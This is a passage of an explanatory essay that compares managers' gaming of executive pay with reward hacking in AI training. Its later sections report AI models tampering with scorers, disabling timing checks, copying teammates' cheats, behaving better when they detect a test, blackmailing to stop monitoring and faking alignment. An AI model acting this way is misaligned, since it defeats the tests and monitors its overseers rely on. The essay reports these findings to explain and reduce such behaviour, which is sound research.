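Managers prefer to be paid now, and they may discount delayed pay more heavily than the company does. Suppose a company promises a manager $1 million in five years. A manager who discounts future pay at 12% a year values the promise at about $567,000 today. If the company's own discount rate is 5%, the promise costs it about $784,000 today. To give the manager $1 million of value today, the company would have to promise about $1.76 million in five years, which would cost it about $1.38 million today.

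Risk adds to this, because the payment may depend on the share price, a later restatement or the judgement of a future board. The SEC expected that some executives would respond to its rule by asking for higher pay or a larger share of it in salary. Salary is not subject to clawback, so that response would weaken the link between pay and performance. However, Erkens and colleagues found lower pay for chief executives at companies with strong clawbacks, though those companies may simply have had boards that were tougher on pay in general.

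Deferral can also make it expensive to change jobs, because employees often lose unpaid awards when they resign. New employers commonly replace the lost awards. Unless the replacement carries the same conditions, an employee can escape malus by moving before anyone discovers the problem.

### British banks and the shorter wait

British regulators imposed much longer delays on bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. From 2016, the most senior managers at large banks had to wait seven years to receive the deferred part of a bonus in full and could receive none of it in the first three. Banks also had to be able to claw back bonuses for at least seven years after the award, or ten if an investigation was under way.

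The British rules can apply without an accounting restatement. A bank must consider cancelling unpaid awards if the employee misbehaves, risk management fails seriously or the bank's financial performance falls sharply. The rules would therefore cover conduct like that at Wells Fargo.

In October 2025 the regulators cut the minimum deferral for senior managers to four years and allowed payments from the first year. They wanted to make British banks more competitive, since rival financial centres had shorter periods or none. An example with £1 million of deferred pay, released as early as each rule allows, shows the effect.

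| | Seven-year rule | Four-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | £200,000 a year in years 3 to 7 | £250,000 a year in years 1 to 4 |
| Value today at a 12% discount rate | about £575,000 | about £759,000 |
| Still unpaid after the second year's payment | £1 million | £500,000 |
| Still unpaid after the fifth year's payment | £400,000 | nothing |

The shorter wait makes the same bonus worth about a third more to the banker. It also leaves the bank with no unpaid bonus to cancel if it discovers bad loans or misconduct after five years, so it must rely on a clawback.

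A longer delay would not necessarily have prevented more harm. Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp (2022) modelled how banks respond when regulators force them to defer pay. In some cases, a moderate delay makes managers more careful about risk. A very long delay makes them less careful, because distant payments are such an expensive way to motivate managers that the bank settles for weaker incentives. The model leaves open whether seven years was too long. That depends on how quickly bad decisions come to light, which differs between a trader whose losses appear within months and an executive who approves 20-year loans.

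## Whether the gains from performance pay exceed the cost of gaming

Deferral, clawbacks and gaming add to the cost of incentive pay. Strong incentives are still worth having if the gains from managers' better work exceed the total cost.

### Piece rates at a windscreen company

Some of the clearest evidence that incentives work comes from Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car windows in the United States. In 1994 and 1995 the company gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates of about $20 a window, while guaranteeing them roughly their old wage, about $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) used records on 3,707 installers, most of whom worked under both systems.

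Output per worker was about 43% higher under piece rates, after adjusting for season and year. In the 2000 version of *Performance Pay and Productivity*, the increase is 44%, and profits rose too. A given installer fitted about 22% more windows than before. Lazear attributes much of the rest of the increase to changes in the workforce, because productive installers became less likely to leave. A given installer's pay rose by about 10%, so the company kept roughly half of that person's extra output.

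Safelite's installers could have gamed the piece rate by rushing. But a badly fitted windscreen usually broke soon afterwards, and the company knew who had fitted it. That installer had to replace it without pay and buy the new glass. Safelite could therefore reward speed without encouraging carelessness.

Piece rates may not explain the whole gain. At $20 a window, an installer had to fit more than 4.4 windows in an eight-hour day to earn more than the $88 guarantee, and the average under piece rates was 3.23. Many installers therefore earned nothing extra for one more window. Lazear suggests the company may have become less patient with people who kept relying on the guarantee. If so, some of them may have worked faster because, like Wells Fargo's bankers, they feared losing their jobs.

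Lazear argues that hourly wages can be better than piece rates when output is expensive to measure or quality matters more. In *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing*, Helper, Kleiner and Wang link the decline of piece rates in factories to more varied products and stricter demands for quality and delivery.

A chief executive's work is even more varied than a doctor's or a teacher's. But Edmans and colleagues point out that the long-run share price captures almost everything a chief executive is meant to achieve for the owners, while doctors and teachers have no comparable single measure. Incentive pay that fails in a school could therefore still work for chief executives.

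### Chief executives who own a lot of stock

One way to look for such an effect is to study chief executives who own large stakes in their companies. In *CEO Ownership, Stock Market Performance, and Managerial Discretion*, von Lilienfeld-Toal and Ruenzi (2014) examined American companies from 1988 to 2010. Shares in companies whose chief executive owned more than 10% returned 6.2% a year more than expected for shares of their type. The figure was 3.5% when companies were weighted by size.

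The advantage was greater where chief executives had more freedom to act. Companies run by large owners also had lower overheads and higher output per worker, and paid their chief executives less.

It is odd that the extra returns lasted, because chief executives' shareholdings are public and investors should have bid up the shares. The study's explanation is that if the price already included the benefit of a chief executive's future work, they could sell at that price and then not do the work.

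These results are weak evidence about ordinary pay plans. The typical chief executive of a large company has a stake of well under 1%, and those with more than 10% are often founders. Fahlenbrach (2009) found that founder-led companies also beat the market, by 4.4% a year even after allowing for the chief executive's stake. Performance also affects ownership. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2008), in *Managerial Ownership Dynamics and Firm Value*, found that managers were more likely to make large cuts in their holdings when their companies did well.

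### Why cause is hard to show

Most other studies of ownership and company value find that companies are worth more when executives own larger stakes, at least up to a point, but several find no link.

Even a consistent link between incentives and company value would be hard to interpret, because boards consider the company's prospects when they set pay. Suppose a software company and an electricity company have the same assets. The software company's value peaks at $10 billion when its chief executive holds 2% of the shares, while the electricity company's peaks at $12 billion when its chief executive holds 0.5%. Each would be worth $1 billion less at the other's level. If both boards choose correctly, the company with stronger incentives is worth $2 billion less than the other, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that stronger incentives reduce value.

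Researchers therefore look for differences in pay that are unrelated to a company's prospects. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, found such differences in multi-year option plans. Some of these plans grant the same number of options each year, while others grant the same dollar value.

Suppose an option is worth a third of the share price, and an industry-wide boom lifts that price from $50 to $60. A yearly grant of 60,000 options rises in value from $1 million to $1.2 million, while a fixed-value grant stays at $1 million. The extra $200,000 is almost accidental. Shue and Townsend also used the jumps in fixed-value grants at the start of a new plan, predicting them from the length of the previous plan.

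Both methods gave similar results. A 10% increase in new options made the share price 2.8 to 4.2% more volatile. This is good evidence that pay changes what chief executives do, but it does not show that shareholders gain. Options could help shareholders if they persuaded a cautious manager to take on risky but worthwhile projects, but here the extra risk came mainly from borrowing, and investment hardly changed.

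A study of shareholder votes comes closer to measuring value. As Edmans and colleagues report, Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal (2017) compared companies where shareholder proposals for long-term executive pay narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. The two groups should otherwise be similar. Where the proposals passed, performance fell slightly at first, but profitability and sales growth were higher in the long run. Share prices also rose when the proposals passed. The study supports longer-term pay, but it does not show whether performance targets help, because the proposals covered both restricted stock and plans with targets.

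### The case for plain shares

Some large investors think companies would do better without performance targets. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, recommends in *CEO remuneration* (2017) that companies pay a substantial part of the chief executive's total annual pay in shares without performance conditions. The chief executive could not sell the shares for at least five and preferably ten years, even after leaving the company. The board would also publish a ceiling on the next year's pay.

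The Council of Institutional Investors' *Policy Overhaul* (2019) makes a similar case for American companies. The council, whose members include large pension funds, suggests that some companies could pay executives only a salary and restricted shares that start to vest after five years and finish after ten. It warns that executives can use their influence and their knowledge of the business to get measures and targets that pay well for ordinary results. It still accepts performance plans if a board can justify and explain them.

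Plain shares give managers less to game because they have no threshold to reach, no definition of earnings to negotiate and no comparison group to choose. The long wait before managers can sell the shares also makes a temporary change in the share price less useful to them.

Critics usually object that plain shares pay managers for failure, because the shares keep some value even when the company does badly. Supporters reply that the board should grant fewer of them, since the manager is more certain to receive something. For example, a board might replace a target of 20,000 performance shares with 12,000 restricted shares.

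| Outcome | Performance shares | Restricted shares |
|---|---|---|
| Share price rises to $75, results at the cap | $3 million | $0.9 million |
| Share price stays at $50, results at target | $1 million | $0.6 million |
| Share price falls to $30, results below the threshold | nothing | $0.36 million |

If the three outcomes are equally likely, the restricted shares cost about $620,000 on average, compared with $1.33 million for the performance shares. With restricted shares, the company pays $360,000 after a bad result but saves about $710,000 on average. It also rewards the manager much less for success, since moving from the middle outcome to the best one brings an extra $300,000 instead of $2 million.

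The saving depends on whether chief executives will accept less pay. Norges Bank Investment Management concedes that they might demand extra pay for the risk of holding shares for so long, though removing the performance conditions would reduce their uncertainty.

In *CEO compensation*, Edmans, Gosling and Jenter (2023) surveyed 203 non-executive directors of British listed companies and 159 institutional investors. Most of the directors said that outside constraints had at some point made them offer a chief executive less than they wanted to. Of these directors, 41% reported no adverse consequences, 42% said the chief executive had become less motivated, and 7% said the chief executive had left. Some of the cuts came during the pandemic, when other companies were also cutting pay, so a company acting alone might have more trouble.

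### Why performance conditions remain common

By 2026 the proxy adviser Institutional Shareholder Services had moved toward the view of investors who favour paying executives in shares they must hold for a long time. But few S&P 500 companies grant stock on those terms, and most still use performance shares.

The popularity of performance conditions is weak evidence that they work. In the British survey, 67% of directors said they would sacrifice some shareholder value to avoid controversy over pay. Most of them would accept only a small sacrifice, but 23% of all directors would accept a moderate or large one. Directors most wanted to avoid upsetting investors.

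Outside constraints led 72% of the directors to offer what they considered an inferior pay structure. Of these directors, 57% used more performance conditions than they wanted. Such constraints led one director's board to put off replacing its long-term incentive plan with plain share awards.

Directors and investors also disagreed about whether chief executives would make better decisions if their incentives were more long-term, with 78% of investors thinking so, compared with 22% of directors. Directors may know more about what a chief executive will accept, or they may be too reluctant to negotiate.

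### Pay and other motives

Both groups in the survey thought other things motivated chief executives more than incentive pay did. The table shows how many rated each motive as important.

| Motive | Directors | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | 92% | 91% |
| Personal reputation | 91% | 96% |
| Bonuses, shares and future pay rises | 76% | 68% |
| The level of pay | 55% | 37% |
| Risk of being fired | 11% | 25% |

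Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do a job well for its own sake. The figures record opinions about chief executives rather than evidence of how they behave, and directors may think well of a chief executive they chose.

Even so, almost nine in ten respondents in each group said variable pay was meant to motivate the chief executive to raise long-term shareholder value. Interviews suggested that a bonus matters partly as recognition, so a chief executive who is already rich may still resent not getting one after a good year.

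A bonus could also weaken a manager's intrinsic motivation, an effect called crowding-out. A chief executive who used to protect research out of conviction might start to ask whether doing so counts toward the bonus. Suppose a manager's own commitment produces $10 million of value a year, and a bonus costing $1 million brings in another $3 million. The company gains $2 million from the bonus, but it loses overall if the bonus also reduces the value produced by the manager's commitment by more than 20%.

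Crowding-out differs from the multitask problem, in which a bonus draws effort away from whatever the company does not measure. The multitask problem can arise even with a manager who never cared about the work. A better measure could solve it, but would not necessarily restore lost commitment.

The Norwegian fund has argued that "engineered incentives crowd out the intrinsic motivation of the CEO", according to BloombergQuint's *World's Largest Wealth Fund Says Companies Pay CEOs All Wrong*. But in its position paper, the fund says that owning shares for a long time reinforces that motivation, so it objects to targets rather than to money in general.

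The evidence that performance pay crowds out executives' intrinsic motivation is weak. Free-text answers and interviews in the British survey suggested that financial incentives may strengthen it. Lazear treats the Safelite results as refuting the idea that paying for output reduces output, but fitting windscreens may involve less personal commitment than running a company. A convincing test would have to measure executives' unrewarded work before and after their pay changed.

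Intrinsic motivation does not always serve the owners either. Respondents mentioned chief executives who expand a company for the sake of size or insist on the best possible product when a cheaper one would earn more.

### The net effect

At Safelite, the gains from performance pay clearly exceeded the cost of gaming. For chief executives, researchers have shown that pay changes behaviour but not that the benefits outweigh the harm. Evidence of manipulation doesn't establish whether performance pay does more harm than good, because a company without incentives might do even worse.

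Some of the measured costs of gaming are small compared with what good management could be worth. For example, companies cut investment around vesting dates by about 0.2% of assets a year, and later restored part of it. If incentives led a chief executive to raise the company's value by 1%, that gain could easily outweigh the cuts.

Fraud costs much more than other forms of gaming. Companies that face SEC enforcement lose an average of 38% of their market value, though part of that fall only corrects an inflated price. If incentive pay made such a case one percentage point more likely, the average cost would be 0.38% of the company's value. A 1% gain in value from incentive pay would still be larger, but nobody has reliably measured the gain.

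The most direct test would randomly assign similar companies to pay executives with performance shares, with a smaller grant of restricted stock that they must hold for a long time, or mostly with salary. Researchers would then compare shareholders' returns, net of executive pay, over at least ten years. They would include companies that replaced their chief executives, since pay also affects who takes the job.

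The test would need many companies. Suppose each company's yearly return typically differs from its average by 30 percentage points, independently of other years and companies. Over ten years, the group for each kind of pay would need about 720 companies, more than the whole S&P 500, before a true difference of one percentage point a year was twice as large as the typical difference due to chance.

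Boards are unlikely to assign pay plans at random. If enough companies held close shareholder votes on replacing performance shares with long-held stock, comparing the companies that approved the change with those that rejected it would be a practical substitute.

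## How far managers' gaming resembles reward hacking in AI

Researchers can run the same AI model hundreds of times under different scoring rules, so studies of reward hacking include controlled experiments. Such experiments would be almost impossible with executives, because nobody can rerun the same company under different pay plans.

### How a reward shapes a model

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as writing a program, and a reward function scores the attempt. The score may come from automatic tests or from a reward model, a second AI system trained to predict which answers people prefer. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

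Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming problem. Three solve it, one passes by copying the expected answers from the test file, and 12 fail. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. A common training method reinforces attempts that score above the average, so it reinforces all four passing attempts, including the cheat. If the problem were too hard for any honest attempt to pass, the method would reinforce only the cheat.

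Hard tasks also seem to make models more likely to cheat after training. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 coding tasks and found that the number of models that reward hacked tended to rise with a task's difficulty. Wells Fargo's bankers faced similar pressure when they could not meet their quotas by selling only what customers wanted.

### Gaming the rule, the timing and the score

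*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested whether AI agents, models that use tools and act with little supervision, would exploit a scoring rule as managers do. It planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that nearly duplicated the training data. The seven agents took shortcuts in 20.8% to 76.1% of cases. Adding a rule about valid solutions reduced the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

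*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes a case that roughly resembles Fannie Mae's postponed expense. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. These chips work in the background, so a timer has to wait for them to finish. The model disabled the wait and returned an answer that the scoring system had already calculated. The cases differ because Fannie Mae still had to record its expense later, while a model's test usually has no later period.

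In other tests, o3 changed how its answers were scored. It redefined "equal" so that any answer would match the correct one, and it replaced an evaluator with one that always reported success. This resembles backdating, where a company changes the record that determines an executive's pay.

METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on another set, perhaps because o3 could see the whole scoring function or because the tasks were harder. Not all of the hacking can be explained by o3 misunderstanding what users wanted. After o3 produced the graphics-chip plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably judged that its hacks were what users wanted.

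### Cheating by example

Backdating spread between companies that shared directors. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads similarly among AI agents. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

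Of the AI agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The rise from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of the example, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read that sentence with no teammate's work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated. The example still had a large effect in a later experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. The cheating rate rose from 44% with none to 96% with one.

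Agents were more likely to copy a cheat if it had been accepted, but many copied one even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents may have taken a method from the record as well as permission. Similarly, a director who has seen another board backdate options would have learned that it happens and how to do it.

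Most of these results come from one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. However, Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The ranking may therefore depend on the model version and the task.

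### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to hack coding tasks in training also misbehaved elsewhere. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

Jose and Stastny found a similar effect in an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. In some training runs the model learned to cheat, and it ended up doing so almost every time. In those runs it also became more likely to misbehave in other scenarios, such as blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking trading rules. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such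 increase.

When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat but showed little of the wider misbehaviour. The model's behaviour therefore seems to depend on both the reward and how the instructions presented the cheating. An earlier replication by other researchers found no measurable benefit from such instructions, so the result may not hold for every model.

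### How often current models cheat

Some newer models rarely cheat on standard tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheat across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports Gray Swan's figures of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

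A low cheating rate may be partly due to a model behaving differently when it detects a test. In a small study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The study used an artificial task designed to encourage cheating, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

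### Who made the comparison

AI researchers borrowed from economics and management long before these experiments. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues listed Goodhart's law as one cause of reward hacking. For example, a designer who notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more might reward it for using bleach, and the robot could then pour the bleach down the drain. They also warned that a system could tamper with the sensor that counts its score, much as o3 later replaced its evaluator.

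Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared reward functions with employment contracts. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation, drafting is costly, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. AI designers face similar limits, so they regard faulty rewards as routine rather than accidental. They also apply the multitask model to self-driving cars, where a strong reward for speed could undermine cooperation with other drivers, which is harder to reward.

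*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) is about what happens to goals that the objective leaves out. One example is a content recommendation system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but rewards only the first two. Because space and attention are limited, the squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100. The table adds invented starting scores and the assumption that no score can fall below zero.

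| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded total | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, an AI system optimizing any fixed objective that omits something people value eventually leaves them arbitrarily worse off, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The system first improves on the starting point and then makes things worse.

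The recommendation system behaves like the manager in the multitask model, except that a smaller bonus reduces the manager's gaming because the manager dislikes effort. The system's objective includes no penalty for effort, so halving every reward would lead to the same final state. Real training usually stops before it reaches an optimum, so actual systems may not reach that state.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that the multitask problem gets worse as models use more tools. They assume that each tool, and each pair of tools that interact, adds at least one quality to check. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 20 tools create at least 210. A developer who checks two qualities per tool would cover at most 36% of them with 10 tools and 19% with 20. The result depends on the assumption about pairs, which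 they do not test.

### Where managers and models differ

Managers already want things such as money, status and free time when they take the job, and a pay plan can only make some actions more rewarding than others. Training, however, shapes a model's dispositions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore attributes misalignment in AI entirely to the designer's difficulty in conveying the right reward. This makes the AI problem easier in principle, because a correct reward would not have to compete with existing wants.

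A faulty reward can give an AI model aims that conflict with its designer's. It can also leave the model with a habit that is harder to remove than a bonus. o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests, so METR takes the model's cheating as evidence of what it learned in training. But an executive who moves to a company without bonuses no longer has a bonus as a reason to game the results.

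Managers can also quit, and they demand extra pay for risk and delay. Developers have an easier task because they do not have to persuade a model to accept its reward. But a model is harder to deter because, unlike a manager, it has no wealth for a company to claw back and no prison sentence to fear.

The law can instead put pressure on people. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that the ultimate principal is always a human, who may be liable for what an AI agent does. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will also need ways to hold AI agents themselves accountable, on the assumption that they will pursue goals in ways their human principals cannot predict.

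Penalties in training work by changing a model's behaviour rather than by threatening to take something away. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalties for detected cheats can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Managers responded to clawbacks in a similar way, by relying less on accounting estimates and more on spending cuts.

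Developers can copy and rerun models, which gives them a large advantage over boards. Before training the model in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its developers had a separate AI agent search the training tasks for exploits. They fixed what it found and repeated the search until it found no more. A board cannot use copies of its chief executive to search a bonus plan for loopholes. But copying a flawed model also copies the flaw, while a dishonest executive usually runs only one company.

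Researchers can also look inside a model. *Breaking Bad* (2026) tracked an internal signal that rose shortly before the hack in 85% of cheating runs. But 73% of honest runs also reached the same level at some point, so the signal is only a warning. Wang and Huang propose calculating in advance which qualities a reward model gives too much or too little weight. A board cannot make a comparable calculation of how a chief executive will respond to a bonus. Being able to copy and inspect models makes reward hacking an easier problem than managers' gaming.

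Shared social norms help people fill the gaps in a contract. AI systems lack these norms, which makes the AI problem harder. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker will walk around it, because breaking it could bring a fine, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase.

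Today's models have learned much about human norms from text, so the gap is narrower than it was in 2018, but they can still interpret a task differently from its author. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a test would measure its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games without disclosing it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on its own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games. The test was small, but it suggests that some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions.

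Clearer instructions do not always reduce reward hacking. Telling o3 not to cheat on one of METR's tasks had almost no effect on its behavior. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

METR also paid people more for higher scores on its tasks, and it knew of only one person who had cheated the way the models did. But people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

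## What pay design suggests for AI objectives

Most remedies for managers' gaming have a rough counterpart in AI. Researchers have tested some of these counterparts, while others rest on theory or on the analogy with pay.

| Remedy in pay | Nearest AI counterpart | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Rating an answer after its consequences are visible | Experiments, mostly with simulated consequences |
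| Clawback | Going back to an earlier version of the model | Experiments on when quality peaks |
| Clawback | Withdrawing a deployed system's permissions | Analogy |
| Several measures | Groups of reward models, gates and written criteria | Experiments |
| Caps and weaker incentives | Limits on the reward, or on how far training changes the model | Experiments |
| Caps and weaker incentives | Choosing at random among good options | Theory |
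| A measure outside the pay plan | A check that plays no part in training | Experiments that rely on such checks |

### Judging an answer by its consequences

Deferring pay gives a board time to learn how a decision turned out. People usually rate AI answers on the spot, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes such ratings as potentially misleading when the consequences come later. A model trained on them can score well by giving answers that raise false hopes.

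In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings. If a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale had it, the chatbot learned to claim that some did. Satisfaction rose during training, while customers' purchases suited them less and less.

In the alternative method, the chatbot was rated only after another AI model had simulated what the customer would buy and what they would find out afterwards. The simulated outcome depended on the product's real features, so the chatbot gained nothing by misdescribing them.

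The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots. Utility in the table is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying a suitable one cheaply.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
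| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so they would not have shown which chatbot was misleading people. But the study does not show how well the method works with human raters, because an AI model also supplied the ratings during training.

Shopping is an easy case, since a customer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) gives a harder example, in which a supplier delivers too little and the customer reduces its orders weeks later. By then the supplier has made many other decisions, and it is difficult to tell which one led to the reduction. A developer may also be unable to wait weeks for each rating. Simulation avoids the wait only if it predicts the consequences well, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge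 that complex, multi-stage situations will need more elaborate simulations.

### Rewarding each step separately

Rating the outcome can backfire if the model can manipulate it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore shortens the period over which a model receives credit for an action.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thorough they were. The reward for the program depended on how many of those tests it passed.

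Suppose simple and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, and the program passes all the simple tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the choice of tests with the sum of both rewards, so it favours simple tests, which total 1.9, over thorough ones, which total 1.5. MONA credits that choice with only the 0.9 for correctness, so simple tests have no advantage.

Ordinary training led the model to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs, as measured by tests not used in training.

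A model rewarded for one step at a time still needs guidance about the rest of the task. Under MONA, an overseer provides it by scoring how useful each action seems for what comes next, before seeing the result. When Farquhar and colleagues let this score depend on results, gaming returned. Their model summarised loan applications and was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. They rewarded each summary according to the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it, and nationality again influenced the decisions.

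Both approaches can be right because they address different kinds of gaming. The chatbot cannot change a television's resolution after making a false claim about it, so the outcome shows that the claim was false. The programming model writes the tests later used to evaluate it, so a good result may only mean that the tests were easy. Hindsight is therefore most useful when the model cannot tamper with the evidence, and MONA when early steps can corrupt later scores. MONA would not stop a chatbot from winning immediate approval with a single flattering answer.

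In executive pay, a shorter horizon usually makes the problem worse. MONA avoids this by making the overseer responsible for judging long-term effects. A board could similarly pay its chief executive for plans that the directors approve in advance, whatever the results, but it would lose the benefit of good plans that the directors did not understand.

MONA has the same drawback. The Go program AlphaGo once made a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A model trained to win an overseer's approval would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor in other ways. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from the open problem of how far an overseer can consider results before MONA's protection disappears.

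### Why a model cannot repay a bonus

Clawbacks deter managers who foresee losing money, but penalizing a capable model after the fact in training may only teach it to avoid detection, as Farquhar and colleagues also warn.

Unlike a board dealing with an executive, developers can go back to a version of the model from before the problem developed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show why this can help in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, using another AI model to check each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. With a weak checker, the medical model's results on an outside benchmark peaked at training step 200. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its improvement, even though the scores the checker gave kept rising.

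Returning to step 200 would recover the lost quality but discard anything useful the model learned later. Training it again with the same checker would probably lead to the same decline. The developer also has to find the point where quality peaked, which the training score did not show.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the model itself. They showed the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how likely it was to give those answers without the rubric. A rising likelihood suggests that the model has absorbed the rubric's criteria. In all four main training runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of when the model got its best score from a panel of stronger AI judges.

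Withdrawing some of a deployed system's permissions limits further damage without changing the model's tendencies. If an AI agent makes improper payments, for example, its operator can require a person to approve each one, much as a board might suspend a manager's authority to sign contracts. The comparison with pay is only an analogy, and it does not depend on the agent fearing the loss of its permissions.

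### When several scorers help

Just as boards combine measures, AI developers can train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 9, 9 and 1, and another answer 6, 6 and 6. The first answer has the higher average, 6.3 to 6, but the lower minimum, 1 to 6. If the score of 1 is accurate, using the minimum correctly rejects the first answer even though two models overrate it. But if all three models make the same mistake and give the first answer a 9, it wins under both rules.

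*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared groups of five reward models with single ones. The researchers used a larger reward model in place of human judgement so that they could measure the true score easily. They made 25% of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters. With these labels, using a group instead of a single model to pick the best of many answers improved the final result by up to about 75%.

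With these noisy labels, averaging the five scores still let quality decline as selection became more intense. Taking the minimum or subtracting a penalty for disagreement prevented the decline. With a penalty of half the variance, the answer scoring 9, 9 and 1 drops from 6.3 to about −0.8, while the other stays at 6.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from real people. Groups again did better than single reward models, especially when the researchers trained each member from scratch instead of adapting copies of one model. But taking the lowest score did worse than other ways of combining the scores. Models in the same group also shared some errors. Models rewarded for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and models rewarded for summary quality wrote ones that were too long.

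Shared errors greatly reduce the value of adding scorers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine AI judges was 0.391. The number of independent judges who would be equally informative is:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With errors this correlated, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

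Training can amplify an error that AI judges share. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The judges had to be strict to teach the models when to abstain, but a majority vote of five judges wrongly rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers in the training data about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training, one model abstained on 85% of the former-state capitals it had previously known, and the other on 95%.

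Measures in a bonus plan can share an error. A false sale raises both earnings per share and return on equity, so using both gives a board little extra protection. The board would learn more from a measure that depends on different evidence, such as cash received from customers.

### Gates and written criteria

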